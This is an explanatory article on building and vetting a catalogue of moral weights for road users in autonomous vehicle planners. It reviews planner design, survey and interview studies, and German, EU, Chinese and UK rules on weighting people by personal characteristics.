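# Encoding moral priorities for autonomous vehicles: building, testing and using a catalogue of road users and situations

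## What a catalogue of moral priorities is and what a car would do with it

An autonomous vehicle is a car that drives itself, with no human ready to take the wheel. Its software constantly makes choices that affect other people's safety, such as how fast to pass a parked van, how much room to leave a cyclist, and how hard to brake when a lorry follows close behind. A catalogue of moral priorities is a proposal for making some of those choices explicit. Experts would list categories of road users and situations, and each entry would carry a rule or a number for the software to use when comparing manoeuvres. "Road user" here means anyone on or beside the road whom the car can harm, including the people inside it.

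Philosophers and engineers have worked out parts of the idea on paper and in simulation, but no carmaker or robotaxi operator has publicly described running such a catalogue in a vehicle on public roads.

### From sensors to steering

A driving system has to perceive, predict and plan. A write-up of a talk on Waymo's robotaxis by AI Engineer (2025) defines perception as understanding the current world, prediction as forecasting its future states, and planning as choosing turns, acceleration and steering.

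To perceive its surroundings, the car uses cameras to read signs and traffic lights, lidar (which times the return of laser pulses) to measure shape and distance, and radar to track speed through rain and fog. Software merges the readings into a picture of the scene and labels the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in it. It then predicts several possible paths for each of them, taking into account that a cyclist moves differently from a car, as Waymo notes. The planner has to find a speed and a course that stay safe across those possible paths.

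A car would use the catalogue mainly in its planner. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with open code. The software generates many candidate paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. It sorts the paths by validity, and a path whose risk exceeds a set maximum remains available only if nothing better exists. It then gives each path in the best group a score that combines risk, lost time and discomfort. It picks the path with the lowest score, drives one time step of it and starts again. With a catalogue, the software would look up each road user before adding up the risks, and multiply that person's risk by the number in the matching entry.

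A catalogue entry is easy to place in a program with a hand-written cost function, but harder to place in the systems that now carry passengers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that both predicts what others will do and generates the car's own path, with a separate layer that checks the result. Such a model has no obvious line of code where a programmer could give cyclists a weight of 2. In principle, a catalogue could still shape the model through training. Waymo trains its driver partly in simulation with rewards and penalties, and the penalty for passing too close could depend on whom the car passed. Alternatively, the checking layer could reject paths that break an entry.

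One research planner already uses something close to the training route. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) use a weight to scale the planner's penalty for coming near or hitting a road user. The weight comes from their Ethical Valence Theory, which ranks road users by what a society finds acceptable.

Another difficulty is that learned systems may not describe the road in a catalogue's categories. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. Waymo's model therefore learns its own way of describing each object. This is a reason not to use a catalogue as the car's whole description of the road. It is a weaker objection to a catalogue of weights, which needs only a modest number of labels that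 the system can report reliably. Waymo also keeps explicit objects and attributes alongside the learned descriptions, partly so that it can check the car's plans, and a catalogue could use those labels.

### One line of the catalogue

An entry has five parts. The values in this example are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | Cyclist |
| Conditions | Riding ahead of or beside the car, with no barrier between them |
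| Weight | 2, where a car occupant counts as 1 |
| Reason | The car brings most of the danger to this encounter, and the cyclist gains nothing from its trip |
| Source | The panel, survey, law or guideline behind the number, with its date |

A person crossing on a green light and a person running across a motorway are both pedestrians, but whether they should carry the same weight is a moral question. If the catalogue's entry for pedestrians has no conditions, both get the same weight, even though nobody has discussed whether they should.

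The car does not use the reason or the source while driving. They are for the people who later have to defend or change the number. Evans and colleagues propose that human experts start with the reasons, by listing the facts that may carry ethical weight where the car will operate, such as whether someone is the car's passenger, and only then write rules that respond to those facts. Evans and colleagues expect the experts to keep revising the result as the law and public acceptance change.

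A car can use such a list only if it can tell the categories apart. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, wrote that autonomous vehicles need "a sort of 'moral status detector'" so that they respond differently to a backpack, an empty car, a dog and a human. Hardly anyone would object to that, but serious disagreement begins with their further suggestion, qualified by "perhaps", that cars also respond differently to different classes of humans, such as old and young or pregnant and not pregnant. The term "moral status detector" also combines recognising road users with deciding how much their safety should count. A camera can pick out a bicycle or a wheelchair, but no sensor can measure how much its owner's safety should count, so people have to decide that.

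### Harm and moral weight

Before any moral weighting, the planner needs an estimate of how badly a crash would hurt someone. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate this harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. They measured harm as the probability of a serious injury and fitted the formula to American crash records, separately for people protected by a vehicle body and people who are not. They deliberately left out age and gender. Risk is then the probability of the collision times the harm.

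The moral weight is a different kind of number. It raises or lowers how much a person's expected harm counts in the decision. With a catalogue in place, the risk part of a path's cost would be

cost = (weight × probability × harm), summed over all road users.

Only harm estimates can be tested against crash data, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the weights. Keeping them separate also helps avoid double counting. A cyclist has no bodywork, so a sound harm formula already gives the cyclist a higher figure than a car occupant in a comparable impact. If the catalogue then gives cyclists a high weight *because they are fragile*, it counts the same fact twice. The Ethical Valence Theory carries this risk because Evans and colleagues build a vulnerability constant into their harm formula and also name vulnerability among the factors that a valence should include. Counting it twice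 can be defended as a deliberate extra margin for people who are easily hurt, but whoever sets the weight should know that the harm estimate already includes vulnerability.

To see what a weight does, suppose a car can pass an obstruction in two ways. Path A carries a 2% risk of serious injury to a cyclist, and path B carries a 3% risk of serious injury to a car occupant. (Risks in ordinary driving are far smaller; these figures keep the arithmetic simple.) The injuries are equally severe, so only the probabilities and the weights matter.

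With equal weights, path A has a weighted risk of 2 and path B has 3, so the car takes A. If the cyclist's weight is 2, A's weighted risk rises to 4 and the car takes B. The choice changes at a cyclist weight of 1.5, the ratio of the two risks, where both paths have a weighted risk of 3. A cyclist weight of 2 means that the car will accept up to twice as much risk to an occupant as the risk it spares the cyclist.

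Over 10,000 such encounters, a fleet that always took A would seriously injure about 200 cyclists, and a fleet that always took B would seriously injure about 300 occupants. A weight of 2 selects B, which leads to about 100 more injuries, and the people who set the weight have to be willing to explain why that is right. They also have to accept that predictions are imprecise. If the true risk to the cyclist on path A is 1.4%, the turning point moves to about 2.1, and a weight of 2 should have selected A.

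Some planners use a ranking instead of weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces collision risk for each in turn. With cyclists at the top, such a planner would choose B even if A exposed the cyclist to a risk of only 0.01%. Because the rule has no turning point, it is easy to state but hard to justify in cases like this one.

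### Unavoidable crashes and everyday driving

A car could use a catalogue both in unavoidable collisions and in everyday driving. When the car predicts that every available action will end in a crash, the weights help it decide who bears the harm. In this situation, the planner by Evans and colleagues stops considering progress along the route and compares the expected injuries, adjusted by the valences. In everyday driving, the weights influence small choices such as speed, following distance and position in the lane. For example, a car that gives a cyclist an extra half metre of space drives that much closer to oncoming traffic.

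Most public discussion has concerned the crashes, usually in the form of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose whether a runaway tram kills five people or one. Many engineers think this a waste of time. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) collects their objections and those of sympathetic philosophers. Trolley cases assume that outcomes are certain, while real sensors give noisy readings. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash, so the car has no choice to make. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car with enough control to select its victim can probably avoid the crash.

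In *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics* (2025), Evans, a co-author of the Ethical Valence Theory, told a symposium to "stop talking about the trolley problem", arguing that the ethics of these vehicles covers much more than critical moments. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a researcher's view that the existing social contract around driving already answers the trolley problem.

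Savulescu and colleagues reply that such cases will occur. A woman pushes a pram into the road, and the car has no time to stop and must either continue or swerve towards someone else. This situation is surely possible, but that does not show that such cases are common or controllable enough to justify a catalogue.

The better reply is to concede that dilemmas are rare and point to ordinary traffic. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), braking, following distance and passing cyclists all involve moral choices about risk. Krügel observes that the engineers' objections do not apply here, because these situations arise on every trip, the car has full control, and braking does not make them go away. If that is right, and it seems to be, crash entries are a limiting case, and a catalogue has to be justified mainly by what it does in normal driving.

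Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran a planner through 683 simulated scenarios, once minimising only the car's own risk and once balancing everyone's risks. Balancing raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that counted only other people's risk did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, and the planner used no catalogue. Still, the results suggest that the way a planner distributes risk matters, and that very lopsided weights could make the overall outcome worse.

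People also seem to care about this distribution. Krügel and a colleague showed 1,807 participants in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and let them move it left or right. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, but participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it.

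This bears on whether answers to crash dilemmas, such as those collected by the Moral Machine survey, can inform everyday entries. In another of Krügel's experiments, a car approached a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other, and the chance of an accident was 1% either way. About 90% of participants would have put the single worker at risk, nearly the same as the 92% in the classic trolley case, where death was certain.

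The car's own passengers are the exception. In earlier surveys where deaths were certain, people wanted to buy cars that protected them whatever the harm to others, whereas participants in the lane study accepted some risk to themselves to spare others. A weight for passengers based on crash dilemmas could therefore be too high for ordinary driving.

### What cars on the road do now

The most recent account from a large operator, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), describes a separate safety system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The system blocks any path that risks a collision. The account mentions no list of moral weights. Waymo may have an unpublished one, but nothing in the account requires one.

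Older patents come closer. Krügel reports that between 2014 and 2019 Google and Waymo patented methods for comparing manoeuvres by their expected risk. These methods include risks to other road users and allow extra consideration for pedestrians. Another Google patent describes keeping a greater distance from cyclists because they are vulnerable. A company can patent a method and never use it, so the patents show only that engineers took the idea seriously.

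Tesla instead trains its network on human driving and relies on it to learn human values from that. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in remarks quoted by Understanding AI that the company gave up its modular software partly because "codifying human values was really difficult". He does not dispute that the values matter. In a post reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", and gave the everyday examples of whether to steer around a puddle and whether to enter an empty oncoming lane for a moment.

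A car trained in this way still gives some people's safety more weight than others', in the sense that the way it drives puts some people at more risk. This weighting is implicit in the network's parameters, and if human drivers pass cyclists too closely, the car may well learn to do the same. A written catalogue might contain worse weights, but a cyclist, a regulator or a court could read them and object.

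## Collecting the entries: experts, interviews and public suggestions

Someone has to choose the catalogue's entries before anyone can argue about their weights. Evans and colleagues leave that choice to their human experts, who list the morally relevant facts before writing any rules. One sample rule gives priority to the car's passengers in an unavoidable collision, unless doing so would kill another road user.

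Evans and colleagues explain the need for such a list with an imaginary coffee machine that decides whom to serve. If customers notice that it serves young men but never old women, they will call this discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or sex. The experts therefore have to look for facts that matter to the people affected, including some that a moral theory would dismiss. For example, if passengers feel that a car they own or have hired owes them some loyalty, Evans and colleagues want that on the list, although utilitarians would give it no moral weight.

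The proposal does not specify who these experts are, how they should search, or how they would notice an omission. Researchers have since tried borrowing a list from medical ethics, interviewing people who work on the cars, and surveying philosophers, but each method leaves gaps.

### A list borrowed from medicine

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) start by criticising the Moral Machine survey. Its designers had people choose between victims who differed in characteristics such as age, sex and social status, but didn't explain why they had picked those characteristics. When participants spared a child, the survey didn't show whether they did so because children are less able to get out of the way or because children have lived less of their lives.

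Gros and colleagues separate what a sensor might detect, such as a person's age, from the moral attribute behind it, which is the reason age might count. They took a first set of attributes from biomedical ethics, where doctors and philosophers have long argued about who should get scarce treatment. They adapted a patient's medical need to mean the harm a road user would suffer, and the cost of treatment to mean delay and damage to the car. They also adapted the argument that smokers have a weaker claim to care, asking whether a pedestrian caused the danger by crossing on red.

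They arranged the result in five levels, from the entity concerned (the person at risk, the car's action or the car itself) down to visible features. Age appears at the bottom of more than one branch:

| Level | One route to age | Another route to age |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entity | Person at risk | Person at risk |
| 2. Broad concern | Utility | Fairness |
| 3. Category | Harm | Fair opportunity |
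| 4. Moral attribute | Perceived vulnerability | Fair innings (everyone should get a certain span of life) |
| 5. Visible feature | Age | Age |

If an entry gives children extra weight without stating why, readers can't tell whether the reason is vulnerability or fair innings. Vulnerability would probably justify giving the same weight to an adult on crutches. Fair innings would not, but it might justify giving a man of 40 more weight than a man of 70.

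To test the list, Gros and colleagues recruited 100 people on campus, 73 aged 18 to 24 and 27 aged 25 to 34, and paid them 10 euros each. For every feature, the researchers wrote a critical scenario, in which serious harm was likely, and a non-critical one from ordinary driving. In one critical scenario, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking. Participants rated how relevant each attribute was to the car's decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and explained their answers. Where several scenarios involved the same attribute, the researchers kept its highest average rating because they wanted to know whether it was relevant in any of them.

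| Moral attribute | Meaning | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Injury to the person | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | Distress, including that of a victim's family | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | Being less able to avoid the car | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility | The person's part in causing the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | Having had less of a normal lifespan | 3.08 | 2.59 |
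| Legality | Whether the car's action follows traffic law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery | Choosing at random | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | Getting there promptly | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social utility | The person's value to society | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Social utility came last even though its score is the highest it received in any scenario. The two kinds of harm scored significantly higher in critical scenarios, while legality and damage to the car scored significantly lower. If that pattern holds, some entries will need separate versions for emergencies and normal driving.

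Participants' explanations showed that they rated psychological harm highly mostly because of family status, since the death of someone with a family hurts more people. But Gros and colleagues also list family status as a feature of social utility, which participants rejected. If a panel removed social utility but kept psychological harm, cars could still favour parents over single people.

The scores are also not weights. Physical harm scored about two and a half times as high as social utility, but participants rated each attribute separately, without making the trade-offs that choice experiments use to estimate weights.

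Participants had several chances to add attributes of their own. At the end, they split 51 to 49 on whether the list completely described the car's decision. The most common complaint was that it ignored the surroundings, such as whether the car was in a city or on an empty country road, and how a crash would affect them. Gros and colleagues responded by adding environmental harm, which covers damage to property, nature and animals. Another suggestion led them to add energy efficiency. Biomedical ethics has no equivalent of either attribute, so they could not have borrowed them from that field.

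Other gaps probably remain. The revised list has no separate attribute for the safety of the car's own passengers, since self-preservation covers only the vehicle's material value. People under 35 on a campus are also unlikely to think of everything that would occur to a lorry driver or someone who uses a walking frame. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be biased. They also refuse to drop any attribute for scoring low, because they think legislators should decide that.

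### Asking people who work on the cars

For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts. Of these, 33 had direct experience developing autonomous vehicles, ten worked in related fields such as traffic management, and three worked for regulators.

The first of their two crash scenarios is a good model for collecting entries. A car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians, whom the interviewer does not describe. The experts had to say what they would want to know before programming a response. Because they had no list to choose from, any feature they mentioned was one they thought relevant. In the second scenario, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied the details, adding people or changing their ages, to see what would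 change each expert's answer.

Eight experts changed their minds in both scenarios and 13 in neither. Eight more changed in only one, 11 wavered without committing themselves, and six avoided the question. Their reasons are more useful to a catalogue than the verdicts:

- Seventeen appealed to the number of lives. Some had a practical motive, since a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's.
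- Ten thought that obeying the rules of the road was paramount, for instance by never mounting the pavement.
- Ten asked who was responsible for the danger or had accepted the risk.
- Five wanted to know about character or social worth. One of them asked, "How valuable are they to society?"
- Three would protect the car's occupants whatever else changed.

The campus participants had ranked the fourth of these reasons last. A panel drawn only from industry could therefore include a few people who would propose entries that most young Europeans reject. The interviews cannot show which reasons matter most, because each expert was asked different follow-up questions and nearly all of them saw the scenarios in the same order.

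In *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026; first published online December 2025) asked about ordinary driving instead. They interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, whose fields included motion planning, law, ethics and traffic psychology. The interviewer asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects should count.

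The answers fell into 13 categories of reasons. Some would be familiar to Gros and colleagues, such as safety, rule compliance, fairness, efficiency and environmental impact. Others come from knowing how cars behave among people. Under "interaction management", experts wanted the car to slow down visibly so that pedestrians could tell it was giving way. Under "cultural adaptation", one expert noted that Dutch cyclists usually ride on until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, which Californians might consider improper.

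No new category appeared after the 14th interview, which suggests that the researchers had found most of the categories this particular group would mention. But several categories, including environmental impact, came from a single expert, so the list might have been shorter with one fewer interview. Sorting the answers was also partly subjective. The researchers independently classified the reasons as moral, strategic, tactical or operational, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons, but agreement was at most 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.18 for operational ones. The researchers settled their differences by discussion.

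### The car behind the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues then showed the same experts a video of a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, which forbids overtaking. The passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight. The full description is in a preprint of the study (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025).

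Many experts expected a car to stay behind the cyclist because its makers program it to obey the law. Only one, the specialist in the legal aspects of these vehicles, said that it *should*. Several others said it should cross the line and pass, because a car following behind makes the cyclist nervous and the resulting queue can create other dangers. Safety was therefore a reason on both sides, which is a problem for any catalogue that lists "safety" as an entry without specifying whose safety, and from what.

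The 18 experts were then asked to rank three parties: the cyclist, who wants a safe buffer; the policymaker, who had the line painted for public safety; and the passenger, who wants to arrive on time. One expert refused, saying that law and safety obligations should decide. Of the other 17, twelve put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. Ten put the passenger last.

From the rankings and the experts' explanations, Suryana and colleagues derived an order of priority:

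1. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first.
2. Regulation and the safety of the traffic system come next, but a car may depart from a rule when following it would undermine something more important.
3. Comfort, efficiency and similar values count only where they do not compromise safety.

The experts ranked a cyclist's safety above a passenger's punctuality, and hardly anyone would defend the opposite ranking. This does not show that cyclists should come before passengers in general, because the exercise contains no evidence about what to do when both could be hurt. Milford and colleagues found disagreement in the boulder scenario, where the occupant's life was at stake. Eight experts held firm that people who get into a car accept its risks, so the pedestrian should not bear them, while three always favoured the occupant.

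Both research groups note that their experts were overwhelmingly Western. Suryana and colleagues also found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and later ones through referrals, which tends to bring in people who already know each other's arguments.

### A checklist from moral psychology

Interviews collect only what people happen to think of at the time. A more systematic approach is the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which divides any moral judgement into three parts: the person's character and intentions (agent), whether the action follows the relevant rules (deed), and how things turn out (consequence). These correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. According to the model, people approve when all three parts are good and disapprove when all three are bad. Cases that mix good and bad parts are hard to judge, such as when a drug dealer drives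 an injured child to hospital with great care but the child dies.

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one of their two stories, a parent, either caring or abusive, is rushing a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident, which gives eight versions. Each participant read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

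All three parts affected the ratings. Across both stories, obeying the rule raised the rating by 2.73 points on average, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The philosophers' preferred moral theories did not detectably change how much each part counted. The researchers take this as a sign that people who disagree about theory could still agree on rules for cars. However, this evidence comes mostly from the school run. The second story, about taking a cat to the vet, fitted the model so poorly that Pflanzer and colleagues repeated their main analysis without it.

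Judgements about these drivers are hard to apply to an autonomous vehicle. A car has no character, although its driving style might serve as a substitute, since people may see hard acceleration as aggressive and giving way as kind. The philosophers also knew how each trip had ended, whereas a planner has only probabilities. Pflanzer and colleagues warn that people may judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk, and a catalogue should not reproduce that difference.

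Gros and colleagues instead criticise the model for naming the three parts without specifying which attributes belong in each. That makes it a poor catalogue but quite a good set of prompts. For any situation, a panel can ask what the trip is for, which rule applies to whom, and what might happen. A panel that has discussed only injuries will probably find that it has overlooked the trip's purpose or the rules.

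### Who counts as an expert

Each study defined "expert" differently. Milford and colleagues chose people who design, deploy or regulate vehicles, Suryana and colleagues chose people with a record of work on them, and Pflanzer and colleagues chose people with a philosophy degree. Gros and colleagues assign the judging of attributes to "experiencers", ordinary people whom a public authority picks to represent society, and used their campus sample in that role. None of these researchers recruited anyone because they used a wheelchair, cycled to work or treated crash victims.

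Engineers know what a car can detect and lawyers know what it is legally allowed to do, but neither group has special standing on whose safety should count for more. If any group does, it ought to be moral philosophers, so the reliability of their judgements matters.

The most troubling evidence comes from *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the philosophers' test in which 457 professional ethicists judged slightly adapted versions of the same two stories. About half read the stories as text, and the rest watched them as animated clips. Viewers gave higher ratings to drivers who obeyed the traffic rule (4.94 on average) than to drivers who broke it (3.28), while readers gave higher ratings to drivers who broke it (5.17) than to those who obeyed (3.79). Readers also rated drivers almost two points lower when there was a collision, but a collision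 made no clear difference to viewers' ratings.

Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the reversal. Readers may have regarded running a stop sign as a technicality. A panel of ethicists could apparently approve or reject an entry about minor rule-breaking depending on whether it was shown as a video. The ethicists' moral theories again made no detectable difference to their answers, but their agreement is less reassuring when the format can change what they agree on.

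The order of cases can have a similar influence. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a 2024 article on moral reasoning, describes an order effect as a change in people's judgement of a scenario that depends on where it comes in a sequence. The article cites work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that order affected the judgements of professional philosophers too.

The order in which people consider cases affects some judgements more than others. In an experiment from *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), participants generally accepted an application involving multiple sclerosis when they considered it first, but tended to refuse it after deciding a similar one involving depression. Their view of the depression case hardly changed with the order. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (2018) links such effects particularly to difficult judgements,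 which are the ones for which a catalogue would most need a panel.

Experts can also be too stubborn. *Biases in bioethics* (2023), a review of the field, notes that bioethicists who change their standpoint are "rarely heard of", and that strong positions persist despite good evidence against them. So a philosopher's opinion may change with the wording of a case but not in response to a good argument.

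It is still reasonable to include philosophers on the panel. Leaving them out would not remove order effects, because laypeople show them too. Philosophers are also trained to find the reason behind a judgement and ask what else follows from it. For example, they might notice that the reason for giving children a certain weight also applies to adults on crutches. The panel is only collecting entries at this stage, so bad suggestions can be removed later, but nobody will set a weight for something missing from the list.

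Cecchini and colleagues favour a "hybrid" approach that combines the intuitions of laypeople with the judgement of ethicists, policymakers, engineers and drivers. The collective procedure of Savulescu and colleagues also tests public preferences against ethical theory. Those collecting entries should use experts mainly to suggest candidate entries and give reasons, and should treat their verdicts with some suspicion.

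### A procedure for a mixed panel

No one has yet run a panel that combines all these methods. One could work as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative.

1. Choose one setting, such as residential streets in a single city. "Driving" is too broad a subject for anyone to search thoroughly.
2. Recruit 30 people. Ten know the vehicles or the law, five work in ethics, and 15 use these streets in different ways, including wheelchair users, cyclists, parents of small children, delivery drivers and older pedestrians. Use open advertisements as well as personal contacts.
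3. Interview each person alone before the group meets. Present scenes with no details about the people in them, as Milford and colleagues did, and ask what the car would need to know. Most scenes should come from ordinary traffic.
4. Only then show the attributes from Gros and colleagues, the 13 categories from Suryana and colleagues and the three prompts about agent, deed and consequence. Ask what is missing from the person's own answers and what is missing from the lists.
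5. Invite suggestions from the public through an open form, and ask for the reason behind each one.
6. Have two people sort all the suggestions independently. Where they disagree, go back to the person who made the suggestion if possible, since the wording may hide two different ideas.
7. Write each candidate as a moral attribute, a visible feature and a condition. Suppose a wheelchair user reports that cars stop across the dropped kerb she needs to get off the road. The attribute is vulnerability, because she cannot step aside, the feature is the wheelchair, and the condition is that the car is about to block her way out.
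8. Bring the group together to discuss the candidates. Give half the members text and the other half video, and shuffle the order of cases for each person. If support for a candidate depends heavily on format or order, mark it as unstable and keep it.
9. Continue interviewing until several people in a row from *each* group have added nothing new. Eighteen engineers may run out of ideas long before the first cyclist has spoken.

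The panel keeps every suggestion at this stage, even those that most members find offensive. It records who proposed each candidate entry, their reason and who objected, so that anyone who later removes an entry has to address the reason for including it.

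## Striking out entries that law or ethics forbids

If a panel keeps every suggestion, its catalogue will include some entries that no car could lawfully use. Reading the rules is not enough to decide which entries to remove, because some rules are only advisory, several apply only to unavoidable crashes, and no clear rule covers some of the disputed entries.

### Which rules bind

Germany has the most detailed rules. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a committee of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry managers and a bishop. This committee, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules as non-binding advice to the government. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another,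 though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is binding. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car must damage one legally protected interest or another, human life has the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, the system may not weight them further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, gives the same requirements for the Act as passed. A car may not drive itself on German roads unless it meets them, and its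 manufacturer must make a binding declaration that it does. The regime is still in use, and parliament amended the ordinance that applies it (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) in May 2026.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force and binding, sets a similar rule for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. As Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024) paraphrases it, a driving system that cannot avoid a risk to human life must operate without bias or discrimination based on personal characteristics.

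A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which EU law makes binding, limits crash entries in another way. Hölzer explains that a car may swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and everyone else, hits nobody in the new path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. A car that obeys these conditions can never avoid one victim by swerving into another, which leaves very little to decide with moral weights. The regulation covers cars whose human driver must take over on request, not driverless ones. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, argues that braking should be the default for both kinds of car.

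The remaining documents are advice or drafts. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by an expert group for the European Commission, makes 20 recommendations. Six concern road safety, and the rest concern data, privacy, fair service and responsibility. Under the fifth, cars "may be required to behave differently around some categories of road users", so that pedestrians and cyclists get the same protection as everyone else. The sixth treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of distributing risk and sets no separate rule for choosing a victim.

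ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), or ISO 39003, is a voluntary standard that manufacturers may certify themselves against. It includes a clause on unavoidable collisions, but its scope statement excludes any "guidance on the desired outcomes" of a car's decisions. A panel could use it as a list of topics, but not as grounds for striking out entries.

China's science ministry released ethics guidelines for driving automation in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* (2025) lists fairness among their basic principles. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes an official as saying that in unavoidable accidents "harm to humans should be minimized to the greatest extent", and also mentions concern about algorithmic discrimination. Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the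 way for ethical automated driving*, adds that the priority on human life covers people inside and outside the vehicle. The guidelines are ethical norms, not a statute, and neither Wang nor Li mentions a ban on using characteristics such as age or sex.

Britain has not settled its rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains a draft statement with ten principles. The draft is not binding, and Parliament has not yet approved a final statement. Principle 6 is to improve safety for all while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is to interact safely with those most at risk, which includes being considerate around cyclists,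 children, older adults and disabled people. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the consultation would run until September 2026 and that a final statement would come before Parliament in 2027.

### Candidate entries against the rules

The table applies these rules to candidates that a panel is likely to receive. "Silent" means the wording doesn't settle the matter. ISO 39003 would be silent in every row, so the table omits it. The two German columns concern unavoidable crashes, while the others also cover ordinary driving.

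| Candidate entry | German commission, 2017 | German law, 2021 | EU expert group, 2020 | China, 2025 | UK draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People before animals | Allowed | Allowed | Silent | Allowed | Silent |
| Number of people | Partly allowed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Age | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, for extra caution | Silent | Allowed, for extra caution |
| Sex | Forbidden | Forbidden | Silent | Silent | Silent |
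| Disability | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, for extra caution | Silent | Allowed, for extra caution |
| Occupation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Type of road user | Allowed | Silent | Allowed | Silent | Allowed |
| Responsibility for the danger | Partly allowed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Some of these verdicts are interpretations. Rule 9's examples don't include occupation, and the German law lists no characteristics, but it would be odd to read either as banning the use of age but allowing the use of income. In China, the concern with algorithmic discrimination might exclude several entries marked "silent", depending on what the authorities count as discrimination.

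The German rules not only permit but require the car to put people before animals. The Ethics Commission adds that the car should accept simple property damage to spare highly developed animals if it can rule out injury to people. Read literally, that condition would almost never hold, because any swerve or hard stop puts somebody at some risk. A panel that wants dogs to count at all would have to specify how small a risk to people the car may ignore. The Commission also noticed a problem with putting property last. Damage to a road tanker can cause an oil spill, so the planner would have to predict the injuries that follow from property damage.

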